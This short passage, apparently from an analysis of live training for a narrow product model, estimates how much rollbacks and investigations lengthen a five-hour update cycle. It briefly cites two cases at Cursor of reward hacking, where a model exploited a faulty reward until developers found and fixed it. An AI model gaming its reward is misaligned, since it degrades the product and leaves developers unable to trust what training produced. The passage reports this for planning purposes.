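For a narrow product, the usual response to a bad update should be a rollback rather than a company-wide halt. If one five-hour cycle in 100 ends in a rollback and a day's investigation, the average cycle gets about 14 minutes longer. Cursor's two cases of reward hacking suggest that a day may sometimes be too short, because the developer has to find and correct the faulty reward before resuming live training. If that took a week, the same rate of incidents would add about 1.7 hours to the average cycle, making it a third longer.
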